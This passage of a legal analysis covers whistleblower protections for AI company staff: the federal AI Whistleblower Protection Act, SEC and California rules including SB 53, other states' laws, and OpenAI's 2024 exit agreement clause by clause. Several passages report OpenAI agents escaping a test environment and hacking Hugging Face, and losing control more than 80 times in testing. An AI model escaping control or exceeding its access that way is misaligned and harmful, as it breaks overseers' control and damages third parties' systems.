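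In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) described how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argued that an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection. Federal law protects warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct.

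Securities law fills part of the gap. If a company raises money by telling investors that it tests every model for biological risks, but managers have secretly cancelled the tests, the company may have misled its investors, and the researcher could report that to the SEC. In April 2026 the agency awarded more than $50 million to a whistleblower who helped it investigate a company that misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). But if a company told its investors the truth about a dangerous model, it would not have misled them.

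### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect such warnings. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, with no exclusion for managers. They could report three kinds of problem:

1. a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI;
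2. a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
3. a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise obtain the most advanced AI technology.

The bill would protect a researcher whose belief was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. It would cover disclosures to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or a manager with the power to deal with the problem, but not to the press or the public.

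An employer could not dismiss, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against someone for a protected report. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", which is useful to former AI staff. If a company excluded a former researcher from a share sale for writing to a senator, the researcher would have a good argument that this was retaliation. The Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation mentions only the terms of employment.

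The researcher would first complain to the Labor Department within 90 days, using the procedure in a law for aviation whistleblowers. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the researcher could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful claimant would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The department or the court could add any other suitable remedy.

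Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force the dispute into private arbitration first. A company that punished someone for a protected report therefore could not use a promise of secrecy as a defence. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but point out that it does not forbid companies to ask for such a promise. They recommend adding a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17. Without one, a company could keep a frightening term in its exit agreement at no risk, and former employees who had never heard of the law would probably obey the term.

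The wording of the second category is flawed. The Institute for Law & AI praised the bill for protecting warnings of danger when no law is broken. Gitau and colleagues agreed with the aim but objected to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which does not appear in the law for government employees. The phrase might require a whistleblower to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could then argue that almost any response, such as a short internal review, was appropriate. The whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief, which should reduce this problem, but removing the phrase would be simpler.

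The bill may also fail to protect some disclosures of trade secrets. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information but does not change the existing trade secret immunity, which requires a suspected violation of law. If a researcher gave a senator secret test results about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected by the bill. The researcher could reasonably reply that Congress would hardly have protected such warnings while leaving the evidence for them exposed to lawsuits, but it would be safer for the bill to address this explicitly.

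Gitau and colleagues also noted that someone whose employer tests a developer's models under an unpaid partnership would not be protected from retaliation by the developer. They wanted the remedies to mention equity explicitly because courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. This would matter especially to former employees, who have no salary to lose but may still hold shares.

### Progress in Congress

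The Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee has jurisdiction over the bill. Senator Chuck Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chair in support. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. As of early December 2026, neither bill appears to have become law.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. This was probably the proposal's best chance of passing, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. It is unclear whether the amendment has survived the negotiations.

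A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's stronger. It appears to be the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their draft would override state AI laws for three years. If the final wording covered state whistleblower laws, AI employees could lose a state protection while gaining a federal one.

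### Comparison with an NLRB charge

The table compares how the federal routes apply to someone who has signed an exit agreement. It includes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as introduced.

| Route | Who is covered | Who may be told | Deadline | Money or protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLRB charge | Employees, but not supervisors or managers | Anyone, if Section 7 protects the speech | Six months | Company drops the terms and notifies signers; sometimes back pay |
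| Report to the SEC | Anyone | SEC staff | None for the report itself | Possible award; double back pay for retaliation |
| Trade secret immunity | Anyone | Officials and lawyers in confidence; courts under seal | None, as it is a defence | No liability under trade secret law |
| Speak Out Act | Anyone who agreed to the term before the dispute | Anyone, about sexual harassment or assault | None, as it is a defence | Courts will not enforce the term |
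| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | 90 days to complain of retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

The SEC offers whistleblowers by far the most money, but rarely for reporting a restrictive exit agreement alone. It pays 10% to 30% of what it collects, and only in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. A penalty the size of Foot Locker's would be too small to qualify for an award. Large awards go to people who report serious fraud, and a restrictive exit agreement may be a small part of such a case.

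A whistleblower can also report to the SEC anonymously through a lawyer, as the people who reported OpenAI did, whereas an NLRB charge reveals the filer's name to the company. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It doesn't cover an engineer who tells a manager about a fraud and is fired before contacting the agency. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities and their contractors.

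A departing engineer could, for example, report a waiver of whistleblower awards to the SEC and file an NLRB charge about the ban on criticism in the same contract. A head of safety would usually have to rely on the SEC alone. If either wants to tell the public about a dangerous model that breaks no law, these federal routes offer little help, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change that.

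## California law and other state law

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in California, where several statutes limit what an exit agreement can forbid. These laws do not depend on who controls the NLRB, and they have no exclusion for supervisors or managers. An employee can enforce most of them in court without waiting for an agency to prosecute. They usually cover only people who work in California.

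### Unlawful acts in the workplace

Section 12964.5 of the California Government Code is the law aimed most directly at exit agreements. It bars an employer or former employer from including in a separation agreement any term that "prohibits the disclosure of information about unlawful acts in the workplace". Before 2022 the section covered only documents that employees had to sign to get or keep a job, or in exchange for a raise or bonus, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 331 (Leyva)*, written while legislators were considering the change.

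Under the section, these unlawful acts include harassment, discrimination and any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. The section does not limit who may hear about them, so a former employee can tell a journalist, a disclosure that the federal whistleblower rules do not protect. A company might argue that the phrase "in the workplace" limits the section to how the company treats its staff, because the section is part of California's civil rights laws. The words "any other conduct" support a broader reading, but the question seems to be open.

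A term that restricts what someone may disclose about workplace conditions must also include a notice, in substantially the statute's words, that signers may still discuss unlawful acts, including "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". A term that breaks these rules is unenforceable.

If a company makes a safety researcher promise never to criticise it and leaves out the notice, the researcher could therefore argue that the whole promise is unenforceable, even for criticism of a model that breaks no law. The company would reply that a court should strike the promise only as far as it covers unlawful acts. The researcher has the stronger argument on the text, because the section makes "any provision in violation" unenforceable without the limiting words "to the extent", which appear in its part on hiring documents.

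The company must also tell the person of their right to consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. They can choose to sign sooner, but the company may not hurry them by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms for signing early.

The section still lets companies ask for a general release of claims, keep the amount of severance pay secret, and protect trade secrets and other confidential information "that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace". It is unclear whether the quoted words also limit the protection for trade secrets. Researchers are much safer describing misconduct in general terms than publishing the test results that prove it.

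### Pay, working conditions and reports of violations

Under section 232 of the California Labor Code, an employer may not make silence about pay a condition of employment, punish someone for revealing their own pay, or require employees to sign a document that "purports to deny the employee the right to disclose" it (quoted by a trial judge in *Doe v. Google*). Section 232.5 applies the same three rules to information about working conditions, but does not permit anyone to reveal trade secrets or proprietary information.

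These sections protect much of what Section 7 of the NLRA protects, but one person can rely on them without acting for or with colleagues, and a head of safety can use them too. Like Section 7, they do little to protect warnings about what a model might do to the public.

Whether they apply to exit agreements is less certain. Both refer to an "employee" and forbid the employer to "require" a signature. A company could argue that it offered a departing engineer money to sign, and that the engineer was free to refuse. That argument is weaker if the company presents the agreement before the last day of work, and weaker still if refusing means losing shares the engineer has already earned.

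Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code bars employers from adopting or enforcing a "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from reporting a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate it. Employers also may not retaliate against employees for such reports, including reports about a former employer. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law or regulation. The section does not apply to policies that protect trade secrets, a large exception at an AI company.

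Section 1102.5 does not expressly cover former employees or contracts. A former employee would argue that a standard exit agreement is a policy in the form of a contract, and that a company "enforces" it each time it sends a warning letter.

An employee can sue under these sections without first complaining to an agency, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). California's Private Attorneys General Act also lets employees sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf and keep a share. In a dispute over confidentiality rules at Google, Baker's *Declaration in Support*, filed for the worker's side, valued the penalties that the staffing company Adecco faced over one worker at $58,900 or more. That figure was based on $10,000 for a violation of section 1102.5 and $100 or $200 per pay period for violations of sections 232 and 232.5. However, penalties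 that build up with each pay period are worth little to someone who has left, and an employee generally has to bring a claim for penalties within a year.

### The whistleblower part of SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of it concerns safety plans and incident reports, but it also added whistleblower protections to the Labor Code. The AGORA database of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The protections apply to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

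California's AI whistleblower provisions protect far fewer people than the rest of the Labor Code does. A "covered employee" is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That includes the head of a safety team, but probably not an engineer who comes across an alarming result while working on training speed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

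Covered employees can report two things. The first is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken any law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

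- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already publicly available in a similar form, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

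Covered employees can also report breaches of SB 53's rules for developers. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer must follow its published safety framework. If managers skip a test that the framework requires, covered employees can report the violation. Engineers outside the safety team can report it too, because SB 53 preserves their right to do so under section 1102.5. An engineer who reasonably believes that the company lied about its tests could probably also tell the press, relying on SB 53 together with section 12964.5 of the Government Code, but no court appears to have considered that combination.

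A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing such information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. It also may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a disclosure. A separate rule forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5, which removes the doubt about contracts for these employees.

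The word "enforce" in SB 53 should cover exit agreements that safety staff signed before 2026. But SB 53 does not mention former employees, and a company could argue that someone who left in 2024 is no longer a covered employee. That reading would oddly bar a company from asking a researcher to sign an unlawful promise but let it enforce the same promise once the researcher had left. A court would have good reason to reject it, since a promise of silence signed on departure has most of its effect after the employee leaves.

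The ban on contracts also has no exception for trade secrets. The federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so a company might sue under trade secret law instead if a researcher gave the Attorney General secret results about a danger that broke no law. The researcher could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation.

Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports from covered employees. They must give whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights by posting a notice at work or sending one each year. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the channel and the notices but criticised the protections as a whole.

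An employee who suffers retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to stop while the case continues, must consider whether the company's conduct would scare other covered employees into silence, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but not to unlawful contracts.

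The table compares the California provisions. None of them excludes supervisors.

| Provision | Former employees | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Code 12964.5 | Covered | Conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful | Anyone |
| Labor Code 232 and 232.5 | Uncertain | Pay and working conditions | Anyone |
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Uncertain | Suspected violations of law | Agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
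| SB 53 | Uncertain; safety staff only | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |

### SB 53 in its first year

No public case appears to have been brought under SB 53's whistleblower provisions so far. Employees may still have used them without the public knowing, because their reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports every year, starting in January 2027.

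OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The whistleblower threshold, however, depends on what could foreseeably happen. A member of OpenAI's safety team who had warned the Attorney General in June that the agents could escape and hack other companies would have had a reasonable claim to protection if they had grounds to think that the damage could exceed $1 billion.

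California Attorney General Rob Bonta appears to want more information from inside OpenAI. In November he sued the company and accused it of obstructing the state's investigation, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of every incident it knew about. The suit is not about exit agreements, and its title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

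A former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI and SpaceX for retaliation under California law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim says that xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. SB 53 was not yet in force then. In the lawsuit, Kim says he complained that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", which fits section 1102.5's requirement of a suspected violation. Kim held a leadership position, so the NLRA might not have protected him.

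### Signing a release to keep vested equity

None of these statutes directly addresses a company that threatens to take back what an employee has already earned. The closest is section 206.5 of the Labor Code, which bars an employer from requiring an employee to release a claim to wages due unless those wages have been paid. A release that breaks this rule is void. The employee would have to show that equity counts as wages, that it was due, and that the rest of the contract is invalid if the release is.

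California defines wages broadly, as all amounts for labour that employees perform, but courts have disagreed about whether equity counts. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that stock options were not wages. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's Supreme Court treated restricted stock as wages. A stockbroker had taken part of his pay in shares that he would lose if he resigned within two years. The court held that he had not earned them because he resigned before then. By that reasoning, a company owes an employee the shares once they have vested.

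Profit units in a private company are neither ordinary shares nor options, so their status is less certain. An employee would point out that the company granted them as pay for work. The company would answer that its equity documents required a release from the start, so the units were not fully earned until the employee signed. That is a serious argument, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the units "vested".

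Even if a court accepted that the equity was wages, the employee might still be bound by the promise not to criticise the company. Section 206.5 concerns releases of claims, and such a promise is not a release, so a court could strike out the release and leave the promise in force. California courts have also let employees release wage claims that were genuinely in dispute, which gives a company a reason to dispute whether the equity was due.

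Ordinary contract law may therefore be more useful, starting with consideration, the rule that each side must give something in exchange. A company gives nothing new when it lets people keep what they already own. If its equity documents made a release a condition of keeping vested units, the company can argue that it let people keep the units in exchange for signing. But if those documents required only a release of claims, the company had no right to demand lifelong silence as well, and it gave nothing for that extra promise. An additional cash payment would normally provide the missing consideration.

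An employee could also plead economic duress. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a developer's agent owed an excavation firm about $72,000 but offered $50,000 if the firm signed a release. The firm was close to ruin and signed under protest. A California appeals court refused to enforce the release because the agent had no honest reason to dispute the debt and had used it to force a settlement on a firm with no reasonable alternative. A threat to cancel vested equity looks similar, but a well-paid AI researcher often does have an alternative, which is to refuse to sign and sue. The argument is also weaker if the employee keeps the benefits for years without objecting.

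Unconscionability seems to fit better. A court looks at how the parties made the contract and at how one-sided its terms are, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. To challenge how the contract was made, the employee could point to a standard form, a short deadline and a threat to their savings. To show that the terms are one-sided, they could point to a lifelong promise that binds only them and that they may not even mention. The court can then remove the offending term and leave the rest, so the employee would keep the equity and no longer have to stay silent. The company would stress that the employee was highly educated and could have hired a lawyer.

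The choice of law could decide the outcome. Equity documents often select Delaware law, and Delaware's Supreme Court has been willing to enforce agreements under which people forfeit money if they compete with their former firm. A company would argue that the same reasoning applies to people who forfeit equity for criticizing it. Section 925 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from requiring people who live and work in California to give up the protection of California law as a condition of employment, unless their own lawyer negotiated that term. Someone whose contract selects Delaware law would need this section to invoke California law, and the company would argue that an investment document is not a condition of employment.

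In California, a former employee normally has four years to sue for breach of a written contract, compared with six months to file an NLRB charge. Unlike the NLRB, a court can award the value of cancelled equity. It can also declare a term unenforceable before anyone breaks it, although the former employee may first have to show that there is a real dispute with the company.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

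New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators removed the original version's section protecting employees of AI developers, including contractors and subcontractors, when they brought the law closer to California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They copied much of SB 53 but left out its whistleblower provisions.

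New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the Labor Law, is broad. It covers former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as about violations of law. People may report to legislators as well as agencies, but they usually have to make a good-faith effort to raise the problem with the employer first. An engineer in a New York office therefore has better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who does not work on safety. The law bans retaliation but does not expressly void contracts, and it does not cover reports to the press.

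Illinois's governor signed an AI law in July 2026. It mirrors California's and New York's laws and focuses on reporting standards, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Since 2025, the state's general whistleblower law has covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, even when nobody has broken a law.

Washington law matters because Microsoft and Amazon are based there. The state's Silenced No More Act of 2022 voids non-disparagement and nondisclosure terms that stop current or former employees and contractors from discussing illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, wage violations or sexual assault at work. It also protects discussion of workplace conduct that violates "a clear mandate of public policy". A safety researcher might rely on this provision if managers had ordered staff to hide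 a dangerous result. An employer that even requests a term the Act prohibits owes $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is more.

### When federal labour law displaces state law

A company that faces one of these state claims may argue that only the NLRB can hear it. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states generally may not regulate conduct that the NLRA even arguably protects or prohibits. Seyfarth Shaw pointed out that this rule can displace more state law than the Act's text suggests, because the NLRB decides what the Act governs. Talking to colleagues about pay is a central Section 7 right, so a state law on the same subject looks clearly open to this argument.

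Google argued that the NLRA displaced state-law claims when three current and former employees challenged its confidentiality rules. The employees relied on sections 232, 232.5 and 1102.5. They alleged, among other things, that the rules kept staff from discussing their wages with a prospective employer and from reporting violations to their managers, lawyers or the government, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Google Inc* (2020). The trial court accepted Google's argument and dismissed the claims, but the appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one. It agreed that the claims arguably fell within the NLRA but applied an exception for matters of strong local interest, according to a legal note on JD Supra.

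The majority reasoned that the NLRA protects people who act together, whereas the Labor Code protects each employee individually. California originally banned secrecy about wages to help women find out whether employers were underpaying them. CELA's *Recent Employment Law Decisions*, a bulletin for employees' lawyers, reports that states have also traditionally set minimum labour standards, which the NLRA was not meant to do. The same reasoning should protect section 12964.5 and SB 53, which have even less to do with collective action.

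The bulletin also advised lawyers to be careful about filing an NLRB charge alongside a state claim. If a former employee tells the NLRB that an exit agreement restricts collective action, the company can quote that statement in state court. The safer approach is to base the state claim on unlawful conduct, individual pay or contract law.

In 2025 California and New York passed laws that let state agencies do part of the NLRB's job by handling some private-sector labour cases while the NLRB was barely working. Federal judges blocked both laws before the end of the year. A recent amendment to Illinois law could be blocked too, because it restricts contract terms that stop employees from engaging in "concerted activity", a phrase from the NLRA.

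SB 53 faces a different federal threat. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. Section 12964.5 and the older Labor Code sections are safer because they apply to every kind of employer and do not regulate AI.

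## The OpenAI agreement tested clause by clause

No court or agency appears to have ruled on the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024, so most conclusions about it are predictions. Below, "settled" means a clear rule or existing decision gives the answer, "arguable" means either side could win, and "unlikely" means the employee would probably lose.

### What signers promised

OpenAI's departure document consists of a letter and a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs. In the letter, OpenAI told leavers that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. The main terms of the contract are:

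| Paragraph | Term | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link to vested equity | The employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested" |
| 5 | Promise not to file claims | No "charge, complaint, claim or lawsuit of any kind" over released claims |
| 10 | Confidentiality-of-agreement | Keep the terms and amount "completely confidential", "now and forever" |
| 12 | Nondisclosure | Keep secret all "proprietary information", including "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies" |
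| 14 | Non-interference | Not to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship with current or prospective employees", suppliers or investors |
| 14 | Non-disparagement | No "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to "any third party" |

Even after someone signed, paragraph 11 let OpenAI take back their equity and recover its legal fees if it proved that they had broken the secrecy or non-disparagement terms. A single interview ten years later could be enough. The non-disparagement term also protects OpenAI's officers, employees, lawyers and equity holders, so criticising an investor might be a breach.

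The published wording is milder in one respect than the first press account, a Vox report, quoted by Willison (2024), that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Paragraph 10 covers only the contract's terms and the amount of money, so someone who said only that they had signed an exit agreement might not have broken it. Few people would have wanted to test this with millions of dollars at stake.

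### The terms under McLaren Macomb

The non-disparagement term would probably fail the Board's current test, which is whether the wording would restrict protected speech more than necessary. Like the hospital's term in *McLaren Macomb*, it never expires, protects a long list of people and isn't limited to the signer's old job. OpenAI could point to two differences.

One limit is that the statement must be made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This helps the company very little, because an engineer who tells a reporter that OpenAI threatened people's shares knows the story will hurt its reputation, and may well intend it to.

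The other is the savings clause, which preserves signers' NLRA rights, but only those that they "cannot" give up by contract. To rely on it, an engineer would have to know which conversations the Act protects and which of those rights a contract can take away. The Board has changed its position on the second question twice since 2020. Judges rejected the savings clauses in the Meta and Honeywell cases, and Honeywell's was clearer than this one. The Board has not yet ruled on either case, so the violation is not settled, but the employee has much the stronger argument.

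The confidentiality-of-agreement term has the same savings clause and is about as vulnerable. Signers may show the contract to their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parents and children, which is more people than the hospital in *McLaren Macomb* allowed, but they are liable if any of those people repeats it. They also can't warn a colleague who is about to receive the same contract, which was one of the Board's main objections in that case. There is a strong argument that the term is a violation.

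The nondisclosure term covers computer programs and trade secrets, which a company may plainly keep secret, but it also covers things a company may not. "Staffing" could include how many people are left on a safety team, and "contract provisions" could include employees' own contracts and the rules on their equity. Anyone who wants to disclose proprietary information needs written consent from the chief operating officer, who is also the executive named to sign the agreement for OpenAI. It is settled that protecting trade secrets is lawful, but the rest of the term is arguably too broad. Paragraph 12 also keeps the signer's original confidentiality contract in force, and the Board would judge that contract separately under its test for workplace rules.

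The non-interference term arguably violates the law, but the case is weaker than for the other three terms. A former engineer who urges current staff to unionise, or tells a job applicant what the exit contract contains, could be interfering with OpenAI's relationship with them. Many readers, though, would take the term to be about poaching staff.

The promise not to file claims is probably lawful, because it covers only claims that the employee has released and makes an exception for charges that nobody can waive. The release in paragraph 6 covers NLRA claims only up to the date of the agreement, and the Board has long accepted releases of a person's own past claims. A challenge to either term is unlikely to succeed. The release's one weakness is that OpenAI's contract offered only units that the employee already had. According to Bandini, the older cases let an employer ask for such a waiver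 when the employee received a benefit for it.

### Vested equity and the 2020 test

The test in *Baylor* and *IGT* would normally protect most of these terms, but it applies only if the offer does not affect what the person has already earned. The Sixth Circuit recorded that the first judge upheld the hospital's agreements under that test partly because they did not affect "previously accrued benefits". Bandini thought Valley Radiology's offer to Leena Mammen would pass for a similar reason, since Mammen had not finished earning her bonus.

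OpenAI's offer looks very different because the company called the units "vested" and made keeping them depend on a signature. Paragraph 9 states that the employee signed voluntarily, which is hard to reconcile with a letter telling them that they were required to sign. In a Vox report quoted by Business Insider, a California employment lawyer called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". An unusual threat can still be lawful, and the Board has apparently never applied *Baylor* to equity.

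OpenAI's best reply is that its grant documents required a release from the start. But in its own letter, OpenAI describes that requirement as "a release of claims agreement", and nothing in the letter suggests that staff also had to promise silence to keep their equity.

OpenAI could also say that it never cancelled anyone's units. That would matter in a claim for lost money, but *Baylor* concerns the circumstances in which a company makes an offer. An employee deciding whether to sign in April 2024 could not have known that the company would never carry out the threat. The agreement arguably fails the 2020 test, and the employee seems to have the better argument.

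Some terms might be lawful even if the agreement fails the test. *Baylor* limited several older decisions to cases in which the company had fired people unlawfully or otherwise acted coercively, so those decisions apply again if the equity threat counts as coercion. One of them, *Shamrock Foods*, struck down a non-disparagement term and a nondisclosure term but upheld a promise to keep the agreement's contents secret. If *Baylor* were restored, a former employee might therefore win the right to criticise OpenAI but still have to keep the agreement's terms secret.

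### The explicit-waiver test and the agency exception

A plain promise not to disparage would pass the General Counsel's explicit-waiver test. Mammen's promise failed only because its exception implied that she could not volunteer information to an agency.

Paragraph 14 of OpenAI's contract has nearly the same flaw. It lets signers obey an order from a government agency, "provided that such compliance does not exceed that required". Read alone, this suggests that a signer may not tell an agency anything it hasn't demanded. Paragraph 5 probably fixes this. Under that paragraph, nothing in the agreement stops an employee from "giving information to, or fully participating in" an investigation by an agency, and the NLRB is one of the agencies named. Bandini identified no such permission in Mammen's contract. A challenge to OpenAI's non-disparagement term under this test is therefore unlikely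 to succeed.

The exception for agencies does less to make the agreement lawful under the current test. It lets an engineer file a charge or answer an investigator's questions, but not compare contracts with a former colleague, speak to a union or explain the problem to a reporter. People often need to do some of those things before they have anything to report to an agency.

A lawyer could argue that the savings clause itself contains an explicit waiver, but the argument would probably fail. Its logic is good, since if the agreement preserves only the NLRA rights that people cannot give up, the signer must be giving up the ones they can. But OpenAI would answer that any right the clause takes away is, by definition, one that the law allows people to give up. The General Counsel also wants the Board to read contracts as ordinary people do, and most people would think the clause was there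 to protect them.

The waiver of money in paragraph 20, which sends disputes to private arbitration, is the better target. The employee gives up any further recovery from OpenAI for taking part in an agency's proceeding, and the waiver has no end date. If an engineer testified for a colleague in 2025 and OpenAI refused to rehire the engineer in 2028 because of that testimony, the NLRB could normally seek back pay, but the engineer appears to have waived that money in advance under paragraph 20. Waivers of claims about future events would be unlawful even under the General Counsel's proposal. OpenAI would argue that the paragraph covers only claims the employee has already released, and the context gives that reading some support, but a violation is arguable under all three tests.

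The table rates the case for finding each term unlawful, assuming that the signer is an employee under the Act and files in time.

| Term | *McLaren Macomb* | *Baylor* and *IGT* | General Counsel's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | Arguable, strong | Arguable, because of the equity threat | Unlikely |
| Confidentiality-of-agreement | Arguable, strong | Arguable, weak | Unlikely |
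| Nondisclosure | Arguable, strong | Arguable, because of the equity threat | Unlikely |
| Non-interference | Arguable | Arguable, weak | Unlikely |
| Promise not to file claims | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Release of past claims | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Waiver of money from agency cases | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

Bandini considered wording similar to the non-interference term's. Mammen's contract barred her from harming the practice's relationships with "current or prospective employees". Bandini thought a reasonable person would read that as a ban on poaching staff or discouraging applicants.

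### The wording under SEC and California rules

The SEC forbids contracts that impede people from reporting securities violations to it. Paragraph 5 expressly allows reports to any federal agency, which weakens one allegation in the 2024 whistleblower complaint, at least for this version of the contract. But three other terms look risky:

- Paragraph 5 waives money that an agency recovers on the employee's behalf. The SEC fined Monolith Resources over a similar waiver. OpenAI could argue that an SEC award is a reward from the government and not a recovery on anyone's behalf.
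- Paragraph 12 requires the chief operating officer's consent for disclosures and has no exception of its own for agencies. A nervous reader might not realise that paragraph 5 overrides it.
- Paragraph 14 requires anyone who receives an agency's order to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly, so a signer could not quietly answer an SEC subpoena.

Each of these arguably breaks the rule. The SEC would generally have until early May 2029 to penalise OpenAI for an agreement signed in early May 2024.

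A simpler objection under California law is that OpenAI's contract lacks the required notice that signers can still discuss unlawful conduct. The contract preserves the right to disclose sexual harassment or abuse, but the notice has to cover more than that. It is settled that OpenAI cannot enforce the contract to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, but it is arguable whether the missing notice makes the whole non-disparagement term unenforceable.

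The seven-day signing deadline usually meets California's minimum of five business days, although an offer sent just before Christmas could allow fewer. Paragraph 23 selects California law, so a signer could challenge this contract without arguing over whether Delaware law applies, though the equity documents might still raise that problem.

### Two people who signed in May 2024

Suppose OpenAI emailed the agreement on 1 May 2024 to two people leaving its San Francisco office, and both signed on 6 May. One was a research engineer who supervised no one. The other ran a team of twelve and decided whom to hire.

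It is settled that the NLRA covers the engineer and that an ordinary charge is now more than two years too late. A charge about the offer had to reach the NLRB and OpenAI by 1 November 2024, and counting from the signature instead would have added only five days.

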